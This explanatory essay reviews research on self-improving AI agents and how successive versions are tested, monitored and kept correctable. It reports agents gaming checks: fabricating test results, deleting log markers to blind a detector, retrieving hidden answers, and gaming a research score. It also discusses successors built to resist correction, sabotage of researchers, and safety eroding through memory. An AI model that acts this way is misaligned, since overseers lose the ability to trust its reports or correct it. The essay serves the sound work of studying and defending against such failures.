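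Much of the gain was genuine. When a newer model replaced the original, the starting agent solved 19 per cent of the tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored twice as high as the starting agent on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages.

But the score that a system uses to pick its best agent tends to exaggerate how good that agent is. Suppose that 80 agents are equally good, and each has a 40 per cent chance of solving any task. On a test of 60 tasks, the highest score would be about 55 per cent through luck alone. In a separate run on Polyglot, the best agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 tasks that had guided the search, but only 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14 per cent on both.

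### An agent that gamed its measure

Zhang and colleagues also used the machine to correct a fault in the agents themselves. During long tasks, the model sometimes made up the output of a test run, reporting that every test had passed when it had run nothing. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever the agent used a real tool. A model that imitated a tool's output would copy the markers too, so markers in the model's own text showed that it had made the output up.

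Over 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means, such as deleting invented results. Another reached 2 after two changes. It had disobeyed its instructions and removed the markers from the log, so the detector found nothing, even though the model could still invent tool results.

The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and saw more gaming when they left it visible. Agents could still game the detector when its code was hidden, because it relied on evidence produced by the agents' own code, which they could edit.

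### Making the improver editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns logs into proposals, and the system cannot change it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single editable program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The scoring stays fixed, and in the main experiments the method for choosing parents does too.

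To test whether the meta agents had become better at making improvements, the researchers took some that had evolved on predicting which scientific papers a conference would accept and on designing rewards for a simulated robot. They gave each one 50 rounds at a new task, building a grader for mathematics olympiad solutions. The original meta agent typically produced graders that scored zero, while the evolved ones produced graders with a median accuracy of 63 per cent. Transferring the meta agent alone gave almost the same result, but transferring the task agent alone gave 10 per cent, so the gain came mainly from the meta agent.

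The contrast with zero overstates the new improvers' advantage, because the starting task agent failed by giving its answers in the wrong format, and part of the gain came from fixing that. The comparison was also based on the number of rounds rather than computing power, and evolved agents may use more computing power per round. When the researchers let both kinds of hyperagent keep editing themselves for 200 rounds, the final accuracies were 64 and 61 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. The experiment did not establish that the evolved improvers, which had a head start, would end up ahead.

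The meta agents invented some sensible methods, such as recording which changes had worked. One also detected that its paper reviewer was accepting 99 per cent of submissions and corrected the reviewer. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, so these experiments are not evidence of runaway improvement.

### Faults that successors inherit

Agents can also learn bad habits from a benchmark. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) evolved self-modifying coding agents on a contaminated benchmark, whose tasks an agent could pass only by leaving out a routine security precaution. They then gave these agents ordinary tasks where the precaution did no harm. In two runs of Hyperagents, the agents left it out of all 30 solutions. Agents that had evolved on a clean version of the benchmark never left it out.

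The researchers next let contaminated agents evolve further on the clean benchmark. The habit remained in all three systems, and in at least 28 of 30 solutions. A general security benchmark did not remove it either. A benchmark aimed at this fault worked better, but the bad instruction disappeared completely only in Hyperagents.

The fault lasted because it did not lower the score. Code without the precaution works just as well on ordinary tasks as code with it, so selection did not remove the habit of leaving it out. Natural selection likewise does not remove a mutation that does not affect reproduction.

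Review by other AI models gave little protection. In one of the systems, a committee of three AI reviewers approved the harmful instructions. In one run, the agent described the practice as bad for security and proposed to limit it, but the reviewers asked only for simpler guidance, and the instruction stayed. When Roesner and Kohno added a reviewer that could veto changes on security grounds, it approved the first harmful change because the agent would otherwise fail the benchmark, but rejected the next.

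These results depended on the circumstances. Several other faults did not take hold, and the Darwin Gödel Machine became vulnerable only after the researchers rewrote a prompt that had steered it towards general improvements. The contamination was also deliberate, but it can happen by accident. Gong and colleagues point out that an agent can store a successful strategy and lose the conditions that made it safe.

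### Rising scores and falling correctness

A score can become less trustworthy when the judge changes with the system or shares its mistakes. Pu and colleagues cite work by Song and colleagues in which AI-written code reviews became more favourable while the code became less correct by an outside measure. They also cite a study in which one model set problems, another solved them, and the two increasingly agreed on wrong answers. In another case, the graders became more lenient without any gain in ability.

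If a model cannot detect that a certain function fails on empty input, it will write code with that error and miss the error when it reviews the code. Rewriting the code until it passes this review removes only the errors that the model can detect, and favours errors that make the code look better. This effect grows with more rounds of rewriting.

Tests that a system writes for itself have a similar weakness. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, reports a false-positive rate of 16.3 per cent for one well-known agent's own tests on a set of Python problems. Suppose one in ten candidate programs is correct, and a test passes every correct program and 16 per cent of the wrong ones. About three in five of the programs that pass will then be wrong. Automatic quality checkers can also give misleading scores, and the same review records a perfect score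 for code that had been deleted.

### What a clean test record establishes

Even honest tests with a reliable judge leave some uncertainty. If a system fails each independent test with probability *p*, then

> chance of no failures in n tests = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This chance falls to 5 per cent when *pn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. So after *n* tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that

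> p < 3/n

After a hundred tests without a failure, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 per cent, and after a million it could be as high as 3 in a million. By the same rule, limiting the plausible failure rate to 1 in 100 million takes 300 million tests without a failure.

More computing power makes it possible to run more trials. If each trial took a minute, 10,000 machines would finish 300 million in three weeks. But the formula applies only if the trials are independent and represent the situations the system will meet, and if the judge recognises every failure.

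Independence often fails because people write tests in batches. If a thousand tests are variations on ten ideas, and a system that passes one variation of an idea passes them all, they count as only ten tests. The bound is then about 26 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. Representativeness is even harder to achieve for a self-improving process, because later changes come from a different improver and act on a more capable system than the changes in the trials did. Many catastrophic failures would also take far longer than a minute to appear.

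A judge that detects only a tenth of failures makes the bound ten times weaker. If the judge never detects a certain kind of failure, the tests put no bound on that kind. This is why the contaminated agents could have passed any number of ordinary coding tests.

### A procedure for testing successive versions

**The evaluator** should run on machines that the system cannot write to, and it should collect its own evidence. If an outside program had recorded each tool call, the agent would have gained nothing by deleting the markers. The system must not be able to read the answers either. Roesner and Kohno found that the solutions to some Hyperagents tasks were still in the history of the files given to the agent, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes retrieved them. The original Darwin Gödel Machine had the same leak.

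People will sometimes need to improve the evaluator. When they do, they should rescore earlier versions by the new standard, because otherwise they could mistake higher scores from a more lenient test for improvements in the system.

**Fresh tests.** A hidden test becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if nobody leaks the questions. For example, a program that knows nothing about the subject could submit 100 random answer sheets to a test of 100 yes-or-no questions and learn only whether each sheet scored above half. If it reverses every answer on the sheets that didn't, then takes a majority vote on each question, the combined sheet will score about 79 per cent on that test and 50 per cent on any new one. A self-improving system that keeps whatever passes can raise its score in the same way without any intention to cheat.

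The final decision on a change should therefore use tasks that played no part in earlier decisions. Developers also need to allow for the number of changes they test. If a useless change has a 5 per cent chance of passing, about 50 in every 1,000 useless changes will pass. One remedy is to set a total error allowance of 5 per cent and divide it among all future decisions, for example 2.5 per cent for the first, 0.83 per cent for the second and 0.42 per cent for the third, with later shares shrinking so that the total never exceeds 5 per cent. SGM, a system described by Pu and colleagues, divides its error allowance across updates in broadly this way.

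**Inherited faults.** Developers should test each new version for every known fault in its ancestors, varying the wording of the tests. The general security benchmark failed to remove the bad habit partly because its task lacked the cue that triggered the habit. Reviewers should also read what a successor inherits, such as stored instructions, tools and notes, because the harmful instruction in the contaminated agents was in plain view.

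Each new version should be compared with the original system as well as with its parent. If the rule tolerates a 1 per cent loss of reliability in each change, fifty changes can remove 39 per cent of it. Ordinary software tests are a weak check on changes in behaviour. In one study that Pu and colleagues cite, a small coding agent's existing tests caught 25.3 per cent of the revisions that changed what it did, while tests designed to detect such changes caught 59.9 per cent.

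**Old and new improvers.** A change to the improver needs its own trial, in which the old and new improvers are given the same starting system, total budget and outside tests. Budgets must match because an improver can look more skilled just by making more attempts. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of finding a good change, the chance of finding at least one is 65 per cent with ten attempts and 88 per cent with twenty. Pu and colleagues cite evolving agents whose advantage over simple search disappeared once both had comparable budgets. They add that the budget should include the resources used to produce the new improver.

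A single comparison shows only that one improver is better than another. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) would require a second round to show that improvement compounds. What the improver learned in the first round must help it make a better revision, and the improved improver must help produce its own next improvement. Luo and colleagues found no robot study that had isolated such a gain.

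Developers should keep a complete copy of every version, including its memory, its training data and the tests it passed, so that they can roll back changes. When they find a fault, they have to withdraw the version that introduced it and everything descended from that version. A faulty agent left in an archive can become a parent again. A model trained on a faulty agent's output may also carry the fault, even if it shares none of the agent's code.

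Developers can also roll back only what they control. As Luo and colleagues note, restoring a robot's software does not repair an object the robot has broken, and deleting an agent does not recall a software package it has published. Developers should therefore test a new version in a sealed environment first, then give it access to the outside world in small steps.

### SAHOO and the measurement of drift

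Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, try to catch small changes before they add up. Their monitor compares each new answer with the system's first answer to the same task, and combines four kinds of difference in a Goal Drift Index:

> index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

Each difference runs from 0 to 1. To compare meaning, the monitor converts both answers into lists of numbers that place similar texts close together, then measures the distance between them. Distribution is the shift in a series of recent answers, structure covers length and layout, and vocabulary covers how often each word appears. The researchers fitted the weights and a threshold of 0.44 to a small set of human-labelled examples. The process stops if the index exceeds the threshold, if an answer breaks all of its explicit rules, or if quality stops rising or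 seems likely to fall back.

They tried this with a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful question-answering, with up to 20 cycles per task. Quality rose by 18.3 per cent in programming and 16.8 per cent in mathematics, but only 3.8 per cent in truthfulness. The average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. The answers broke no rules in programming or mathematics, but they broke rules 170 times in truthfulness, more than half of those times by making things up.

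The experiments provide little evidence on whether the monitor would keep a self-improving system safe. The model's weights never changed. In each cycle it received feedback on its last answer and was asked for a better one, which is closer to revising a draft than to building a successor. Every run used the monitor, so the results can't show whether it prevented any drift. The averages are low partly because runs were stopped once they passed the threshold. The paper also gives two incompatible figures, 27.5 and 91.5 per cent, for the share of tasks that settled down within the limit.

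A deeper problem is that the index measures how different an answer looks. Suppose a model rewrites a correct answer in a new layout, with differences of 0.2 in meaning, 0.3 in distribution, 1 in structure and 0.6 in vocabulary. The index is 0.445, and the process stops. If the model instead inserts the word "not" into a safety instruction, this might produce differences of 0.05 in everything except structure, and the index is only about 0.04. Correcting a false first answer also counts as drift.

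Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their index measures distance from the starting behaviour, even if that behaviour was bad, and that a system designed to evade the index might succeed. The index could still be useful as an alarm that prompts people to look more closely, but a low reading is not a good reason to accept a change.

### What would show that the tests are good enough

A convincing trial would measure how often bad changes pass the tests. One team would run a self-improving system for several hundred generations, including changes to its improver. A second team would slip faulty changes in among the system's own proposals. Some faults should have no effect on ordinary scores, and some should appear only after several generations. Others should be designed to pass the tests by a capable AI that knows the testing procedure. The people running the tests would not know which changes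 were faulty.

If the testers rejected all of 300 planted faults, the 3/*n* rule would put their miss rate below 1 per cent for faults of those kinds. Whether that is good enough depends on how often the system proposes such faults unprompted. If one proposal in 10,000 were catastrophic, a miss rate of 1 per cent would let through one catastrophic change per million proposals. Reducing that to one per 100 million would require the testers to miss no more than one fault in 10,000, and showing that they met this standard would take about 30,000 planted faults, all rejected.

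The trial would also need a set of tasks that outside experts judge and whose results never influence which changes the system keeps. If acceptance scores rose but the experts' ratings did not, the tests would have failed, however many planted faults they had caught. Finally, the team should roll back a faulty branch, let improvement resume, and check that the fault does not return.

No system described here has passed such a trial. The experiments on the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents mostly measured ability. When Roesner and Kohno deliberately introduced a fault through the benchmark, the systems' own selection and review failed to reject it.

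## Keeping the aim through many generations of change

Testing changes one at a time does not show what happens to an aim over a hundred changes. Current AI systems are trained networks with memories and tools attached, and they can lose parts of their good conduct during ordinary improvement. The old argument that builders need only get the first system right, because a capable agent would preserve its own aim, works for an ideal planner but not necessarily for these systems.

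### Why an agent would guard its aim

Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses, because he does not want people to die and can see that he would kill if he took the pill. Omohundro uses the same reasoning to argue that an agent will protect its aim.

The reasoning's two premises are that Gandhi foresees what the pill will do and that he judges that future by what he wants now. If he mistook the pill for an aspirin, he would swallow it. He might also swallow it if he cared only about satisfying whatever desires he had later.

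Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned these premises into theorems. Their agents can rewrite themselves at any step, including the utility function that scores outcomes. One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and values winning. A bug lets it send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest score. Suppose the agent now wins 60 per cent of its games, and would win 1 per cent if it stopped caring which moves it made. Three kinds of agent would compare the options differently:

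| Agent | How it predicts and judges the future | Value of no change | Value of the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 0.6 | 1 | Makes the change |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming that its way of choosing moves stays the same | 0.6 | 0.6 | Indifferent, so it may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, allowing for how its new version would play | 0.6 | 0.01 | Refuses |

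Only the realistic agent meets both premises. Everitt and colleagues prove by induction that it keeps acting well by its original utility function, however many times it modifies itself. A version that chooses the best actions by that function will not install a worse successor, because doing so would be a bad action. The next version therefore also chooses the best actions, and the same reasoning applies to it. An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) covered an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain, while the newer theorem holds however the agent breaks ties.

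The theorem assumes that the agent plans perfectly and knows what each modification would do, though Löb's theorem makes this hard to prove. It also protects only the utility function. If a realistic chess agent's utility depended on a program that reports whether it has won, the agent would still have a reason to tamper with that program.

### When planning is slightly imperfect

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped the assumption of perfect planning. Their agent receives between 0 and 1 unit of value per step and discounts the future, so that each further step of delay multiplies the value by γ, a number slightly below 1. A perfect future is then worth 1/(1 − γ). At the start, the agent's choice may fall short of the best one by up to ε. After *t* steps in which it could modify itself, the expected value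 lost from then on can be as high as

> min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) )

Suppose γ is 0.99, so that a perfect future is worth 100, and the agent's margin of error, ε, is 0.1. A change that would make the agent worthless from step 700 onwards has a discounted loss of only about 0.09. Because this is smaller than ε, the agent may accept the change for no good reason, even though anyone who depends on it at step 700 would lose everything. Heavier discounting makes this worse. If γ is 0.9 and the error is the same share of the total, the agent may accept a change that makes it worthless after about 66 steps.

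Errors in the agent's knowledge do not grow in this way. If an agent plans perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.001 per step, it never loses more than 0.2 out of 100, because it preserves its slightly wrong aim as well as it would preserve the right one. But this bound holds only if the aim is nearly right in *every* situation. A proxy with heavy-tailed errors is badly wrong in a few situations, and a strong search will find them.

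These results are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not predict that real agents will deteriorate so fast. Their model gives people no way to correct the agent, and they take the results as a reason to study correction.

### Would an AI decline to build its successor?

An AI that wants to keep its aim may not know how to pass it on to a successor. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that such an AI would have the same reason to fear a more capable successor as people have to fear a more capable AI.

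Suppose an AI is rewarded in training for making paper clips, which it does by bending metal, and it comes to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips is faster, and comes to value casting. It scores higher than the first AI but competes with it for metal. Using the same reward did not reproduce the first AI's aim, which is spread across billions of weights that neither people nor the AI can read. An exact copy would need no retraining, but if it valued only the metal it bent itself, it would also be a rival. Salib considers faster hardware a fairly low-risk improvement, though even a much faster copy might develop new priorities.

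Whether an AI holds back from self-improvement depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning a successor with its own aim. Salib expects recognition of the danger to come first and alignment last, because most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance machine learning, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicted that progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if the decision were up to the AIs.

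An AI that recognises the danger could still decide to gamble on a successor. Suppose it expects to achieve 10 units of its aim on its own, 100 through a successor that shares the aim, and none through one that does not. It should build the successor if the chance of a shared aim is above 10 per cent. If it expects to achieve only 1 unit on its own because people will soon replace it, a chance above 1 per cent is enough.

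The argument also fails for a short-sighted AI. A system that cares only about its score on the current task has no reason to care what its successor will want, and a reward-seeking model may be close to this. An AI that had learned to align successors with itself could also build them without fear, and would fix its aim in all of them, whether that aim was good or bad. Salib answers that if alignment were so easy, people would probably have solved it too. But the AI's task could be easier than ours, because it only needs to pass on the aim it has, while people must first work out what they want.

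The most important exception in practice is an AI that people direct. Salib excludes narrow tools that people use to improve AI, and acknowledges that people could advance AI themselves. This is roughly what has happened. Anthropic's models do a growing share of the company's AI development because the company assigns them the work, and progress has not levelled off. An AI that did refuse to help build better AI might not be safe either. Salib suggests that it could corrupt researchers' data or plant bugs in their code to stop them, which would mean resisting human decisions in order to protect its own aims.

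### Drift in trained models

Current models do not reliably meet either of Gandhi's conditions. Developers or automatic procedures usually choose the changes, and nobody foresees all the effects.

The simplest case is fine-tuning a finished model on a new set of examples. According to *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), Qi and colleagues were the first to show that training on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, makes a safety-trained model refuse fewer harmful requests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) summarises other studies, which found that examples with lists or mathematical formats did the most damage, and that training on long chains of reasoning could weaken safety even more. The result on reasoning matters here because better reasoning would be one of the first targets of a self-improving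 process.

One possible cause is that the model learns to comply in general. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes harmless requests reworded so that a safety-trained model tends to refuse them. The researchers train the model to give ordinary, harmless answers to these requests, which can also make it more likely to comply with harmful ones.

An agent's behaviour can drift without any change to its weights. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave agents built on seven models a memory of their own past work, all of it on harmless tasks. With every model, the agents then carried out harmful requests more often on all three benchmarks. To test whether longer prompts caused the increase, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. In that experiment, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37 to 51 per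 cent with the memories, but only to 38 per cent with the extra instructions. The memories recorded how to complete tasks and contained nothing about when to refuse. Adding memories of refusals made the agents carry out fewer harmful requests, but also made them refuse harmless ones.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise without an attacker as an agent improves itself. They studied changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the arrangement of steps it follows).

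| What changed | Measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of harmless web tasks, GPT-4o | Harmful requests carried out | 37% | 50% | Zhao and colleagues |
| The same, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Harmful requests carried out | 17% | 23% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Strategies drawn from three rounds of coding tasks, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | Shao and colleagues |
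| Workflow tuned for coding scores, Qwen2.5-72B | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | Shao and colleagues |

The tuned workflow generated three answers and combined them. This looked harmless, but the combining step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request was often the most dangerous.

The speed of the drift varied. In one experiment, a model set itself coding problems and trained on its solutions for 200 steps, and its safety declined gradually throughout. In another, a customer-service agent with a memory behaved consistently for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed.

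Repairs helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent. Extra safety training after self-training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original rate. This was a base model without the full safety training of a released product, so a model with that training might decline less. Gong and colleagues caution that evidence of harm from a single update does not establish drift across many updates.

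### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A successor can also inherit a trait that nobody can see in its training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and tests its limits. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for instance, and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then train a "student" model on the rest and ask for its favourite animal. The student often says it loves cats, though it has never seen the instruction.

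Nief and colleagues used 10,000 number sequences for each trait. In one experiment, the share of a student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent. But the effect was fragile. The share was between 13 and 20 per cent when they tested the same student with a different standing instruction from the one used in training. The effect also appeared only with low-rank training, a method that uses less compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

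*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise finds the effect only in low-rank training, and mainly when teacher and student start from the same model. A successor trained on its predecessor's output may well meet both conditions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can also pass between different models if the teacher's tasks cover many subjects. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that one trait in the teacher can shift a different trait in the student, so testers who look only for the teacher's known faults could miss the change.

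This is weak evidence that aims pass from one generation to the next, since liking wolves is much simpler than having an aim. But it shows that unwanted traits can still pass to the next generation after someone has read the training data or filtered out everything suspicious.

### A simple model of accumulating error

Suppose a number measures how far a system's aim is from the intended one, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means that the system is no longer of any use to people. Each round of improvement multiplies the inherited error by *k* and adds a small new error:

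> error next generation = k × error now + 0.01

If the first system has no error, the error grows as follows:

| Generations | k = 0.8 | k = 1 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.87 |

With *k* at 0.8, the error settles at 0.05, where each round removes as much error as it adds. With *k* at 1.2, the system is useless by generation 17, and the error passes 1.8 by generation 20. More careful engineering would delay this failure but not prevent it. Halving the new error in each round halves the level at which the error settles when *k* is 0.8, but it delays the failure when *k* is 1.2 by only about four generations.

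The value of *k* also determines how much an error in the first system matters. If that error is 0.5 and *k* is 0.8, the total error falls to about 0.06 after twenty generations. If *k* is 1, the original error remains in full and new errors raise the total to 0.7.

An agent that preserved its aim perfectly would have a *k* of exactly 1, because it would pass on any error in that aim unchanged. *k* can fall below 1 only if each round compares the system with what people intended and fixes some of the difference. *k* rises above 1 when errors help to produce more errors. For example, a system with a slightly wrong aim may choose training data or write tests that favour the same mistake. Selection can also add new errors in every round. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that safety measures usually reduce performance somewhat, so a process that selects only for performance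 tends to remove them.

Using a single *k* is a simplification. The value probably differs between kinds of error and may change as systems become more capable. It may also depend on the size of the error, with small errors fading and large ones growing. In that case, one bad round could decide the outcome, as one refund did for the customer-service agent.

### Keeping k below one

*k* depends on the process around a model as well as on the model itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied language models that repeatedly rewrote small programs to make them more efficient. One program had to check for permission before each protected action. A rewritten version saved time by storing the answer and reusing it until a version number changed, and it passed every test. The researchers then introduced a new kind of permission that someone could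 withdraw without changing that number. The original program still worked, but the rewritten one kept performing protected actions after permission was withdrawn.

In 22 of 48 runs, the process kept choosing an unsafe program because it relied on scores from before the change, though its archive held a correct program every time. When the researchers recalculated the scores, no run ended with a program that was unsafe on the original tests, but three ended with one that was unsafe on a separate set of tests.

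Some processes detected the fault but did not fix it, because they keep the current version when every proposed replacement fails, even if the current version has failed too. In 14 cases where this happened, going back to the original always restored safety and keeping the current version never did. Processes that tested everything fully, or returned to an older version that passed the current tests, ended with correct programs and still cut running costs by more than 43 per cent.

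Unlike these programs, an AI's aim has no precise specification or correct original. Stricter acceptance rules can also slow progress. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports that safeguards cut the share of harmful updates from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, but made the process miss 16.5 per cent of improvements. The checks agreed with results on new tasks only about 56 per cent of the time, so the safeguards worked mostly by rejecting more changes rather than by judging them better.

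### Measuring k

Watching one line of successors is a poor way to find *k*. After three generations from a perfect start, the error would be about 0.02 with a *k* of 0.8 and about 0.04 with a *k* of 1.2. No existing test of a model's aim can detect such a small difference. By the time the difference was clear, a line with the higher *k* might be beyond repair.

A better method is to start with larger errors. Researchers could plant a small fault in one copy of a system and a larger fault of the same kind in another, then put both through the same round of improvement. If the errors go from 0.10 and 0.20 to 0.09 and 0.17, the gap between them has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.08, so *k* is 0.8. The new error affects both copies equally, so it cancels out. After three rounds, a planted error of 0.20 would become about 0.13 if *k* is 0.8 and 0.38 if *k* is 1.2, a difference that is much easier to detect.

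The researchers would have to repeat this with different kinds and sizes of fault, with more capable systems, and after changes to the improvement mechanism. They would also need many lines of successors, because *Beyond Endpoint Performance* found that severe losses were concentrated in a few lines and that average performance could improve despite them. Each measurement should compare a system with the intended aim, or at least with the starting model, as Sahoo and colleagues do.

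Two successors may share a fault because both inherited it or because both were exposed to the same bad data. Gong and colleagues recommend tracing where each change came from to distinguish the two cases. The bad habit that persisted in Roesner and Kohno's coding agents suggests a *k* close to 1 for faults that do not affect the score, but there is little evidence about other kinds of fault. Pu and colleagues found that studies of reused improvement mechanisms focus more on gains in ability than on whether constraints survive or people can still intervene.

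### Stable aims and corrigible successors

People can bring *k* below 1 only if the system lets them correct it, and an agent that guards its aim has a reason not to let them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their realistic agent would resist if its designers tried to fix a mistake in its original utility function. An agent meant to learn its values gradually might likewise rewrite itself to stop learning, since new values would lead it away from its present ones.

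The conflict is sharpest when an agent builds a successor. Suppose the agent's aim is slightly wrong, and by that aim a future without correction is worth 10 and a future with correction is worth 2. If people have a 30 per cent chance of correcting a corrigible successor, that successor is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 to the agent, while one that resists correction is worth 10. The agent therefore has a reason to build a successor that resists correction, even if it would not resist correction itself.

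Designers could try to remove the incentive by giving the agent a bonus of 8 whenever people make a correction, so that both successors are worth 10. Soares and three colleagues examined this approach in a 2015 paper on corrigibility. They found that the agent no longer has a reason to make its successor resist correction, but has no reason to make it corrigible either. The agent would leave out the off switch if doing so made the successor slightly faster.

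Another approach is to make corrigibility part of the aim, so that the agent values a successor only if people can correct it. The agent would then have the same reason to preserve this property as to preserve the rest of its aim. But correction is hard to define well enough. An agent could leave every means of correction in place and influence people so that they never want to use it. An agent that is uncertain about the aim would also have a reason to accept correction, but later generations may be very confident about it.

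The most reliable approach for now is for people to control what the process installs and to test how each successor responds to correction before it replaces its parent. This does not depend on the parent's motives, but it does require tests that a more capable successor cannot recognise as tests.

Complete corrigibility would be dangerous too, because anyone who stole access to the system could change its aim. A constitution is a better model, because it can allow amendments to most of its text while making the amendment procedure very hard to change. In a self-improving system, the rules about who may correct it and how would stay stable, and the rest of its aim would stay open to revision.

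Researchers could test whether a system's acceptance of correction lasts by giving the system a known mistake in its aim and letting it produce twenty generations of successors. In each generation, they would offer a small performance gain for weakening the means of correction. They would then order the same correction in the first and twentieth generations and compare the responses. The correction should go against what the system currently values, because a system that already agrees with a change has no reason to resist it.

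## Using AI to do the safety research for its successors

It would take an enormous amount of research to audit every new model, plant faults for testers to find and measure whether errors shrink between generations. If each generation arrives within months or weeks, people will not have time to do it alone, so AI companies plan to hand much of it to AI. In 2023 OpenAI's Superalignment team, which has since collapsed, set out to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* Jan Leike, who co-led the team and now works at Anthropic, thinks this is much easier than aligning a system smarter than people.

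Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, describe how such a plan would run. People first establish that Agent 0 is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Many copies of Agent 0 then work with human researchers on ways to align Agent 1, and on tests of whether those worked. Everything they find goes into an overall safety assessment, which estimates

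> P(agent N+1 is not scheming, given the evidence)

If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which joins the team that assesses Agent 2. People do a smaller share of the work each time. The hope is that if each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, its predecessor will be able to do the research needed to align it. Because Agent 1 will help to assess Agent 2, the assessment of Agent 1 has to cover both its aim and whether people will be able to judge its research.

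### A weak teacher and a strong student

In April 2026 Anthropic published a test of whether agents can do some of this research unaided. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose a problem that resembles people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A small "teacher" model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a larger "student" model learns from the labels. The aim is for the student to end up much better than its teacher. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

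> PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (student's accuracy if trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, and the student would be right 80 per cent of the time after training on correct labels. If the student reaches 70 per cent after training on the teacher's labels, its PGR is 0.5.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results on a forum. They reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and did much worse, though they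 still scored almost three times as high as the researchers.

The agents' methods mostly made better use of the student's existing knowledge. One, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how often the teacher mislabelled different kinds of example, combined this with the student's tendencies before training, and retrained the student on the corrected labels. Another scored 0.75 by keeping the half of the examples whose labels best matched how the student grouped them. Methods like these need a student whose judgement is already fairly good.

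That may explain why the methods transferred unevenly. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, where its initial judgements were weaker. Wen and colleagues also tried the 0.78 method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which chance could explain. They suspect their way of reading the model's initial preferences was too crude, and they tried only one idea, so this is weak evidence against the methods. Still, the 0.97 comes from two small models, and nobody has reproduced it on a large one.

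### Hacks that nobody predicted

The agents also tried to game the score. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct and told the student to choose it, which made the teacher unnecessary. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be right.

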